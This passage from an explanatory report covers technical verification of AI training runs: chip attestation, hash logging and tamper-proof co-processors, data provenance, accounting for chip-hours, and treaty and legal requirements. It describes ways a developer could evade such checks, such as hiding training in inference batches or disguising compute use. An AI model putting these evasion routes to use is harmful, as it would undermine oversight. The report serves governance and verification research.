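Parts of such a system are already on the market. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Nvidia's H100 graphics processor contains secret keys added at the factory, accepts only signed firmware, and produces reports that another processor can verify. Nvidia designed these features to protect customers' data in shared data centres. A large training run uses hundreds or thousands of graphics processors, but according to an older source that Ansari cites, the features didn't work across several at once, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would allow this.

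When Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026, systems that inspectors could rely on against a determined developer were still at the design stage. One design, FlexHEG, puts a second processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. This processor monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip, signs records of the training, and erases its keys if someone opens the case. In another design, by Shavit, the chip's built-in software saves hashes of the weights at intervals, and inspectors compare them with the developer's transcript. Ansari classes both as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

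### Where the data came from

A commitment fixes which data the developer used, but doesn't prove where the data came from. A developer could collect answers from a competitor's model, label them as the work of its own staff, and commit to the file. A cryptographic proof, an exact re-run and a signed log would all confirm that every training step was correct. Akgül and colleagues' system also commits the developer to a list of sources and licences, but committing to the list doesn't make it accurate.

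Balan and colleagues find that current systems can't fully verify how a developer collects, filters and converts raw data. The most progress has been with photographs. Some cameras sign each picture, but cropping or resizing it invalidates the signature. The developer can instead prove that the edited picture comes from a signed original. An early system took about five minutes to prove this for a 128-by-128-pixel picture, while a newer one takes under a second to prove that the only change to a very large picture was blacking out parts of it. Most text on the web has no signature on which to base such a proof.

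A trusted computer can also certify that it fetched a page from a particular website. Allen and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the page is correct. It also doesn't show that the site had the right to publish the page, since a pirated novel can be correctly certified as coming from the site that posted it.

The problem is easier to solve when a trustworthy supplier provides the data. A bank that licenses customer records to a developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to the permitted records before training, and the developer could then prove that it used only those records. No single supplier can do this for text collected from millions of websites.

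Exact replay has one practical advantage over a zero-knowledge proof, because the auditor has to see the data and may notice that a supposedly original text is a copied novel. With a zero-knowledge proof, someone has to decide in advance what to check for. For example, a check for exact copies of a book would miss a version with a few words changed in every sentence.

### Whether other training took place

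If the seed and the declared algorithm fix the starting weights, a complete proof rules out hidden steps between the start and the committed weights. But the proof covers only that run. The developer may have kept training the model afterwards, or trained a second one without proving anything about it. If the developer also proves that its answers come from the committed weights, customers can be sure they aren't getting answers from a version trained further. A secret second model could still have written the declared model's training data, so hidden training can affect even a model with a complete proof.

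To detect an undeclared training run, an inspector has to account for how the chips were used, because proofs of declared runs don't reveal undeclared ones. Shavit's proposal and FlexHEG both aim to make this possible, and it is the main advantage of hardware over the other two approaches. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and signed logs account for 7 million of them. The missing 200,000 are about a seventh of what the Allen Institute used to train Olmo 3, and enough for a good deal of fine-tuning. The inspector would also need to know that there are no other sites, since chips outside the system don't produce signed logs.

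Cankaya's work on inference may help inspectors test a related excuse, that a developer's chips were answering users' questions when they were really training a model. An inspector could rerun a random sample of the declared answers and check that the results match exactly. Because batch size can affect rounding, this might also expose extra work hidden in the same batches. Some extra work could still go undetected, because Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results.

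Less precise methods need no new chips. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. However, researchers obtained that figure with cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on users trying to disguise training as other work.

### What treaties would need and what laws require

Most arms-control proposals for AI are modelled on nuclear agreements. According to Ansari, Belfield proposes an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, along with an agreement on chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ramiah and colleagues want chips that stop after a set amount of computation. Ansari finds that such proposals depend on chips that measure their own use, proofs that training complied with the rules, and ways to verify both without revealing secrets, and that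 none of these is good enough yet for a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that developing the metering would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

A treaty may not need perfect security. Ansari argues that chips should reliably reveal tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, because it is probably impossible to make a chip that a state can never break into. Cankaya similarly considers a state that cheats only when it expects to get away with it. Ansari rates inspectors' visits to data centres as ready for use, though they can't provide continuous monitoring.

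Domestic law requires much less. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, but another order revoked it in January 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by voluntary agreement. In a review, Ansari concludes that all three relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to check them. On that evidence, no law in these three jurisdictions required technical proof of training as of April 2026. Such a requirement may have been adopted later that year or in another country.

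If a law demanded such proof, a regulator would also have to decide which proofs to accept, since Balan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs in 2025. A proof of one run shows that the developer used at least that much computation, but a developer claiming to be below the EU's threshold has to show that it used no more. Ansari lists ways to stay below the threshold on paper, including fine-tuning an existing model and distilling a larger one. To detect these, a regulator would need to know about the parent model and the origin of the data as well as the declared run.
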